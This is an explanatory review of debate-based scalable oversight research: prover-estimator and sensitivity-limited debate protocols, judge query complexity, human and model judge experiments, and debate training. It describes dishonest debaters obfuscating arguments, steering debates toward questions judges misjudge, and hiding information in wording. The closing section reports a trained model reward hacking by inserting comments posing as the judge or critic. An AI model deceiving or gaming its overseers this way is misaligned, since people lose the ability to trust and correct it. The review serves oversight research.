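Doubly efficient debate assumes that Alice can write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge. In principle, such an argument exists for anything a model can compute, because human judgement is also a kind of computation, and one general-purpose computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. A network may answer in a moment using a rule of thumb learned from its whole training set, and justifying that rule to a person might require going through much of that data.

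Two of the paper's three authors later added a second oracle to the model to describe this situation. The first oracle still represents human judgement, and the new one represents the debaters' intuition. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question that the human oracle can, and possibly more, and people can check any of its answers by using a longer series of human judgements.

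Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that rest on the debaters' intuition, and each takes 1,000 human judgements to justify. The full argument would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only the 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she justifies it with another 1,000, so she writes 2,000 in total. With a third level of the same kind, she writes 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

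Bob, the honest debater, can find the flaw when the debaters' oracle can answer every question that comes up. He then knows which answer is false, even if no person could have told him. He can't find it when Alice claims to know something for which the oracle's answer is "I don't know". She can invent 1,000 answers, one of them false, and Bob cannot find the false one without expanding them all. Using separate oracles for human and machine intuition thus distinguishes a limit on human intuition, which debate can overcome, from a limit on machine intuition, which Alice can exploit.

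Bob could respond by testing whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. If she says that a number has no factors in a certain range, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she lies. But Alice may notice that the test problem differs from the original and admit that she can't solve it. She may also choose a kind of problem for which Bob can't make solved examples, such as finding an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a prescribed value. If Bob could choose the value, he could pick an input first and hash it, but when the value is fixed, he can't find a matching input either. Nobody has worked out in general when such tests are possible.

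### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took another approach. In **prover-estimator debate**, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
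2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She also gives a few subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for now, and the judge works out what they imply. If Alice named the right direction in step 2, Bob pays her the difference between this result and his earlier probability. If she named the wrong one, she pays him.
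5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges one, and the last payment depends on that verdict.

Step 4 checks whether Bob is consistent. If he says a claim is 90 per cent likely, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 per cent, Alice can say "too high" and earn a positive reward on average. Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

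Suppose Alice uses the obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps. Bob knows that its conclusion is false, and he spreads his doubt evenly.

| Splits so far | Steps in the disputed part | Bob's probability that the part is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 1 | 512 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 256 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 128 | 7/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023/1,024 |

These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing on average before the last round. A person then judges the remaining step. If Alice has said that Bob's estimate is too low, she wins 1/1,024 of a point when the step is right, in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point when it is wrong. Her average gain is zero, and she could do better only if she knew where the wrong step was.

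Similarly, a code reviewer who reads an enormous, tangled function may be sure it contains bugs without being able to point to any. In an ordinary debate, the programmer would win. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer gives low probabilities to the programmer's claims, and the programmer has to supply reliable tests to show that those probabilities are too low.

For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. This is close to computational indistinguishability, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced for encryption. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If some simple test that uses Alice's own abilities can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates.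 After a limited number of these adjustments, no such test succeeds.

### Arguments that survive small errors

The same caution that protects Bob from a liar can hurt an honest Alice. If all 1,024 steps of her argument are sound, a dishonest Bob can still give the estimates in the table. Alice then wins 1/1,024 of a point in the last round, as a lying Alice does in nearly every debate. It would take about a thousand debates to tell an honest Alice from a lying one, so for this kind of argument the protocol is no better than having Bob guess.

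An honest Alice can count on a clear advantage only if her argument is *stable*. Each time she breaks a claim into subclaims, the claim's probability must not be too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims' probabilities. The step is **ρ-stable** if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the whole claim is off by at most ρ times ε.

If 8 of 12 studies find a drug effective, Bob can overturn the claim that most do by rejecting 2 of those 8. If he picks the 2 at random, he doubts each of the 8 studies with probability 1/4. An error of 25 percentage points on each study therefore causes an error of 100 points on the whole claim, so ρ is 4. If the claim required all 12 studies to be sound, he could reject one at random. An error of about 8 points on each would then cause the same 100-point error, so ρ would be 12.

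Suppose the claim about the majority is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 40 per cent, an error of 60 points. To be consistent, he has to be off by at least 15 points on some subclaim, because 4 × 15 = 60. Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error. The payments grow by a factor of ρ in every round, so the penalty for an error of 15 points is now as large as it was for 60 points in the previous round. Bob therefore can't reduce his penalty by spreading the error over many claims, and eventually either he gives an honest answer or a person supplies the correct one.

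This makes a large difference over several rounds. Suppose each claim depends on 12 subclaims and the debate has three rounds, so the full argument has 12³ = 1,728 parts. If every step is 4-stable, training needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates before it can tell an honest Alice from a liar. If every step needs all 12 subclaims, training needs on the order of 1,728 debates, which again is no better than searching at random.

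The main theorem combines the two halves. In a debate with d rounds, an honest Alice who knows all the answers and argues stably earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any other Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. So if stable arguments are available for almost all questions, Alice answers almost all of them correctly in every equilibrium where she commits to her strategy first. Bob has to come second because the proof constructs his strategy from Alice's, whereas in the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues studied, the verifier had to commit first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice gets.

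Stability matters only for getting useful answers. Without it, Alice still can't gain by lying, but she may not get much reward for telling the truth either. Developers can detect this because her average reward falls below the level the theorem predicts for honest play.

The Lipschitz condition for noisy judgements and the robustness that the single-prover protocols require are similar restrictions.

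### The estimator's computing bill

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the comparison depends on how the debate is set up. If each claim has q subclaims and the question has length n, Bob may have to run Alice's strategy a number of times proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η².

The factor 2^(3q) comes from tracking every combination of true and false subclaims. With the 12 studies, the factor is about 69 billion, so in practice q has to be very small.

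Suppose instead that each claim has three subclaims, that any two of them are enough to establish it, and that all three agree. Then ρ is 1.5. In a debate of ten rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed about 1/86 of a point, and η has to be much smaller than this for her to gain by being honest. If η is 1 per cent of this, the formula gives about 11 trillion times n, leaving out the constant factor. The full argument has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 parts, so writing it all out, as in doubly efficient debate, would be far less work for the debaters.

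Each additional round triples the size of the full argument but multiplies Bob's work by only a little more than ρ², or 2.25. Bob therefore does less work than the full argument would take if the argument is long enough, but in this example it would have to be absurdly long. When ρ² is larger than q, as with the drug studies, the formula never shows Bob doing less work. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a trained network might estimate well with far less work. Nobody has proved how much is necessary.

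The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob. His estimates are adjusted by comparing them with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The finished Bob doesn't need the true answers, but training has to find him, or someone equally good, without them.

### What remains open

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six current authors found and fixed it. The July 2026 revision measures errors in the overall probability of each subclaim, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the answers to other subclaims. The theorem holds under the corrected definition, but the revision leaves most practical questions open.

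The main uncertainty is how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that could change with small errors in many imprecise claims. They hope that questions fall into two groups. The first includes experimental science and legal disputes, where arguments often rest on many pieces of evidence and may be stable. The second includes mathematical proofs, which fail if one step is wrong, but which debaters could write in Lean for a computer to check.

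One of the researchers who first described obfuscated arguments has replied that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the original examples. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the sound arguments that look the same, and the protocol rejects those too unless they are stable. This seems right for the physics debates, where honest arguments also depended on long chains of claims. The protocol removes the incentive to lie with such a chain, but it doesn't let an honest expert use one.

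UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, refers to the earlier definition of stability and points out that most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debate about whether a bridge is safe might begin by specifying the loads it must carry. If that description is wrong, no later evidence can make up for it. The theorem assumes such steps are known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI suggests that accidental mistakes in these steps may do less harm than deliberate ones, so a weaker condition might be enough to prevent the deliberate ones.

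Evidence can also look more independent than it is. Ten studies that use the same faulty data may look like ten separate pieces of support for a claim, and an AI system could present such evidence on purpose. UK AISI asks how people could recognise this, and whether debates could settle questions about independence too.

An honest Alice also has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick. Bob has to know whatever Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger. The game doesn't include counterarguments, which were central to the debates of 2018. UK AISI wants to bring them back without reintroducing obfuscation, and to find a protocol that guarantees honesty even for questions the models can't answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a debater might hide information in the wording of its subclaims.

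The theorem also doesn't establish whether ordinary training reaches the equilibrium it describes. In 2026, Guan and Hou presented what they call the first complete test of the protocol in *When Debate Fails: An Empirical Study of Incentive Misalignment in Prover–Estimator Games*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts whose answers they could verify. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the paper's title indicates that the incentives still went wrong. Such a result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a Bob who keeps Alice honest may exist even if training never finds him.

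## Does a human judge behave like the verifier in the theorems?

In the theorems, a debate ends with a judge who checks one small point correctly. In practice the judge would be a person, who has limited time, makes mistakes and shares many mistaken beliefs with other people. Theorists have shown that this person may have to read surprisingly little. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people judge what they do read well enough.

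### Twenty-three bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in a debate by how many bits the judge has to read, from the input and from what the debaters wrote, to reach the right verdict. The paper calls the smallest number that suffices for a problem its *debate query complexity*.

Suppose Alice claims that a string of a million bits contains an even number of 1s. For every position, she writes down whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, ending with "even". If her claim is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the one before, and Bob names its position, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, two of Alice's entries and one bit of the string, for a total of 23 bits.

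If a circuit with m operations can solve a problem, the judge has to read at most about log₂ m + 3 bits. The same method reduces the judge's work in the 2018 debates about problems in PSPACE, where the judge runs a polynomial-time computation on the whole debate. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can name any step she got wrong. The judge then reads only a fixed multiple of log n bits for an input of n bits, even for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

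A judge who reads so little can't settle anything harder. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, and uses each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than nᵃ different places. For n = 1,000 and a = 2, the judge reads about 20 bits and can reach fewer than a million places. A table of polynomial size can therefore list everything the judge might do, and the debaters can leave out whatever the judge would never read, which leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Strictly speaking, these debates settle the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the machine also receives a table of hints that depends only on the length of the input.

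The same counting shows that 23 bits is close to the minimum for the even-or-odd question. The answer depends on all million bits, so the judge must be able to reach any of them, and 19 reads have too few possible results to lead to a million different bits. Tossing coins hardly helps, because a judge who does so and accepts an error probability of up to 1/3 still has to read at least 17 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 reads are enough for a million-bit input, however hard the problem, but their formula gives somewhat more for hard problems. If the judge's computation takes a trillion operations, it gives 43, which is still very few. Proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 reads would be a breakthrough. It would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n operations, and the best bound anyone has proved is about 5n.

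These results measure the judge's work by the number of bits read, not the effort of understanding them, and they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge must read if the debaters are weaker or if some steps depend on human values.

### A debate in which Bob can pick at random

Bob can't name the wrong step if Alice's argument is obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate deals with this by having Bob estimate probabilities, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument:

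1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Together these must imply her answer.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the two return to step 1 to debate it.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

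Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. By picking one of the 66 at random, Bob has a 26 per cent chance of finding an error, even if he can't tell a good paper from a bad one. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Under a limit of 4, she would lose for relying on such a narrow majority.

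To measure an argument's sensitivity, one assigns each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With the narrow majority, each of the 50 papers gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

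The weights need not be equal. Suppose a bridge counts as safe if engineers worked out its loads correctly and at least two of three inspectors passed it. Alice says that the loads are right and that all three inspectors passed the bridge. An error about the loads is enough to make her conclusion false, so that subclaim gets a weight of 1. The inspector subclaims make it false only if at least two of them are wrong, so each gets 1/2. The weights sum to 2.5, and Bob picks each subclaim in proportion to its weight, so he picks the loads 40 per cent of the time and each inspector 20 per cent of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/2.5, or 40 per cent.

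With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a lie leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The chance that a false answer survives 300 such debates is less than 1 per cent. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 parts, but 300 debates need only 300 human judgements.

This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each individual question and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training. Alice must still have a stable argument and be able to answer all her subclaims correctly.

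Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking people questions can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and the argument has three levels, a checker that is right at least two times in three needs at least 22 human answers, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. In general, this minimum grows in proportion to ρᵈ, as does the number of answers their protocol uses. Because the bound applies to each argument separately, they call their protocol instance-optimal.

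In the theorem, the human answer is correct by definition, so an honest Alice wins every debate and a single loss shows that she lied. But if people misjudge one simple claim in 100, an honest Alice would lose about 3 of her 300 debates and have only a 5 per cent chance of losing none.

### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Judges had limited access to the text, and the debates did not make them more accurate.

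In 2023 Michael and colleagues used questions of the same kind, but the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

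Khan and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2024 with language models as debaters. Judges were more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments. Under consultancy, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

These experiments are a special case because the judge lacks information, not ability. If one sentence in the hidden text settles the question, the debater with the right answer can point to it, and the judge will understand it. Overseeing a more capable model is often harder, because a judge may have a whole mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on mathematics, coding and logic with model judges, in which debate had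 a smaller advantage over consultancy. It also points out that consultancy is an artificially weak comparison, because the consultant often has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

Two later studies tested people on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both, with access to reference sources, and judges could question it over three rounds.

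Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, and gave the debaters no hidden text. They asked about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human decisions over five experiments.

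| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate helped the judges but consultancy did not. The judges often started with the wrong answer, so the improvement from debate is encouraging for oversight. But the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study still got three claims in ten wrong after a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

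The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is larger, but the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not much better than chance. With an average of about 100 decisions per experiment, the margin of error is around 10 points either way. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to other questions on the same topic. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect.

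All of these judges had to weigh two whole arguments, whereas the judge in the theorems on recursive debate decides one small point. Zhang and colleagues describe a closer test from 2020, in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Small questions can evidently be hard, perhaps because people need context to answer them.

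### What a majority vote can't correct

A judge can be wrong because of a moment's inattention or a belief that most people share. Taking the majority answer from several judges helps only with the first kind of error.

Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are random and independent, the majority vote of 21 judges is right 97.4 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the judges share a misconception about one question in ten, so that each is right 25 per cent of the time on those questions and 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority vote of a large panel is right on only nine questions in ten.

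| Number of judges | Only random errors | Shared misconception, average question | Shared misconception, question on which it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 89.5% | 0.6% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 90.0% | Under 0.1% |

In the last column, adding judges makes the verdict worse. A dishonest debater would benefit from ending every debate on one of these questions, and debaters choose where a debate goes. Training could teach them to steer debates this way without anyone intending it, because it rewards them for reaching any question that people misjudge in their favour. Researchers call this *judge hacking*.

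A prover may also be able to lead a judge into error. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants argued for a false answer in 140 sessions where the judge had begun with the right one, and they changed the judge's mind in about half of them. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions. An opponent therefore offers some protection, but only if judges don't share a bias that makes the false side more convincing.

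Some theorists suggest using diverse juries, whose members are less likely to be wrong about the same things. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges, and a weighted vote gave the best result for people, at 65.3 per cent. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise. They argue that alignment needs much more research on all five from cognitive and social scientists.

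### Letting Bob overrule the judge

The safety case for debate by Buhl and colleagues assumes that human judges make no large systematic errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to replace this with the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

He adds a rule that lets Bob mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable before the debate starts. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. For example, if ten independent lines of evidence support her claim and any six are enough, Bob would need to mark questions that affect five of them.

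Bob can't write out a list that covers every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The judge resets Cliff every time, as in cross-examination, and also asks Cliff about randomly drawn questions to make sure that Cliff rejects at most a fraction ε of them.

The difficulty is deciding what "all questions" means. Irving considers two possibilities. One is the questions that people normally face. People may be right about almost all of these, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and people could be wrong about most of those. The other is the questions that debates actually reach. Developers can observe these questions, but they have no particular reason to think that people rarely get them wrong.

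A reader also pointed out that Bob can mark everything relevant to a debate if he chooses his marks after seeing its topic. The reader's example was whether a particular computer program ever stops, but the same would apply to a contract. Suppose the range covers the passages of 10,000 contracts of equal length. If ε is one in a thousand, Bob can mark every passage of ten contracts, including the one under debate, and Alice can't win even if that contract is flawless.

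Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. The second approach would measure how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much people make.

In a separate comment, Irving points out that human bias could lead to the wrong answer even if someone followed every branch of the argument. A debate that faithfully reproduces that answer will also be wrong. He thinks a protocol can protect against some kinds of systematic error, but the original theorems don't need this protection.

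### Counting the human's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in their protocol for a person who questions a single model. Instead of treating human answers as correct by definition, they include the person's mistakes in the calculation. Each check has two numbers:

- **q** is the highest probability with which a false claim passes the check if the person carries it out correctly.
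- **c** is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. The probability that it passes is then at most 1 − c(1 − q).

One of their examples is a claim about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A model claims that C is the product of A and B. Multiplying A by B is a lot of work, but Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker check in 1977. The person picks a random column t of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. Take these matrices:

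A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 51),

where the semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. With t = (0, 1), B gives (6, 8) and A then gives (22, 50), but C gives (22, 51), so the check exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed. The check catches this error whenever the second entry of t is 1, which is half the time. For any false C, it fails to catch the error with probability at most 1/2, so q = 1/2.

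Suppose the person carries out 99 per cent of these checks correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. It passes four checks with probability at most 6.5 per cent, and five with probability at most 3.3 per cent. The person therefore needs five checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent.

If the claim is true, each additional check is another chance to reject it wrongly. If the model gives a usable answer 99 per cent of the time, a true claim passes each check with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. That guarantees at least a 90.4 per cent chance of passing five checks, but only 88.6 per cent for six. If the person also wants a guarantee of accepting at least 90 per cent of true claims, exactly five checks will do. The verifier in a classical proof never makes a mistake and can repeat the protocol any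 number of times.

Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with direct multiplication of two 20 × 20 matrices. In their example, the person has the same total effort available for either method and multiplies the matrices correctly 93.8 per cent of the time. A correct multiplication would expose any error, so the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim is 6.2 per cent, which misses the 5 per cent target. The five small checks meet both targets. This advantage depends on the assumed difficulty of each task. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it meets both targets too.

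Other tasks fare much worse. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, picking one at random each time and judging it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the schedule violates one requirement, each check exposes this with probability at least 0.9 × 1/100, or 0.9 per cent. The schedule would have to pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5 per cent. The chance of judging all 332 correctly is less than one in a trillion, so the calculation can't guarantee that a good schedule would pass. Checking each requirement once would make more sense.

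No people took part in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the values of c in these examples are assumptions. Measuring c takes more than an average test score, because the guarantee requires c to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever the model has said before, including when its answers are accurate but confusing. A person who gets 99 per cent of checks right on average may do much worse on the checks that a dishonest model makes difficult.

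## Do trained networks play as the theorems assume?

Even with a reliable human judge, the debate theorems hold only for debaters who play optimally. Training would have to bring the networks close to an equilibrium, in which neither debater could win much more often by changing its strategy. For this to happen, the networks must produce the best arguments often enough for training to reinforce them, and each debater must keep competing with the other.

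Small departures from perfect play can matter a great deal. If Bob picks out the false half 99 times in 100 in the halving debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, he would follow a lie through all 100 rounds in only about 37 per cent of debates. An honest Alice would still win every debate, so training would favour honesty wherever she can find the true count. But a win for Alice would be weak evidence that she had told the truth.

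Averages can also hide failures. Suppose Bob plays perfectly except on one question in 100, where he never finds the winning objection. Finding it would raise his overall win rate by at most one percentage point, so the debaters are very close to an equilibrium, yet Alice can lie about all of those questions. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the equilibrium might sometimes miss arguments but would not mislead the judge on purpose, though they admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

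### Choosing pixels for a weak judge

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came close to optimal play because it didn't train the debaters. Irving and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. An honest player and a liar, who both saw the whole image, then took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge. The player whose digit the judge rated more likely won.

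The players could not lie about a pixel's brightness, because the program copied it from the image. They could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. Before each move, a search program played out 10,000 continuations and obtained the judge's verdict on each, which would be impossible with a human judge.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie can change |
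|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The figures for debate give the share of images on which the honest player won. In the version with a fixed lie, the players played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the honest player had to win all nine. In the other version, the liar won if the judge ended up preferring any false digit, so it could switch from one lie to another as the pixels appeared. Making the liar commit to a claim raised the honest player's win rate by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

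Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that were not black, so an honest player couldn't refute the claim that a 5 was an 8 by showing the gap where an 8 would have a line. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction probably explained the pattern.

Random pixels are a weak comparison, because even a single player trying to persuade the judge may choose more informative ones. Researchers later repeated the experiment with such a player, as in consultancy. With a fixed judge, the harder the single player searched, the more often it settled on false answers, while debate stayed about as accurate as averaging the judge's predictions over random parts of the image. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that the players chose, debate had no clear advantage. In this game, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by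 stopping the other player from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### Debates before weaker models

Language models can both choose evidence and make arguments. Khan and colleagues got favourable results from debates about texts the judge could not see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the results were more mixed. In a later replication, debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. When the judge lacked skill rather than information, more persuasive debaters did not make the judge more accurate.

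*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when debate helps a weak judge, using programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In three of the five pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them.

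The first condition is a reason to be cautious about debates between equally weak models, but it need not be an obstacle to oversight, where the critic should be more capable than the judge. The second condition may be harder to meet. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after debates, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgements in the same way.

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement and instructed it not to concede. This is a clean test of the judge, but it can't show whether debaters learn to choose the true side, as the 2018 proposal requires. To test that, researchers have to train the debaters and let them choose their own answers.

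### Early training by self-play

In self-play, a model improves by competing against copies of itself. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a setup that combined self-play with a judge trained on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The judge read the whole debate instead of focusing on one disputed point. The researchers expected this to make debates less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take a lot of resources to settle, or even be impossible to settle.

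In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained debaters on the reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against versions from other stages of training, then checked whether more skilled debaters led the judge to more accurate verdicts.

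They did, and debate was the only method tested with a statistically significant improvement, according to a co-author's talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The talk also explains why the team trained its own judge. In earlier work, an AI judge had accepted consultants' answers about 90 per cent of the time. If consultants argue for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge is right only about half the time, which makes debate look better than it is by comparison. The new judge was *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a 70 per cent chance should be right about 70 per cent of the time.

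### Training against a fixed judge

Two years later, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a much more capable model and let it choose its own answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the rewards, and the researchers wanted to know whether an opponent could stop the model from learning to exploit that judge.

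A single model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured her, for example, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. This judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not learn during training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

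| What determined Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain was only two percentage points, but without a critic the model's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. Debate kept accuracy close to its peak, which is useful because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

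Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice did not develop these habits but still took shortcuts.

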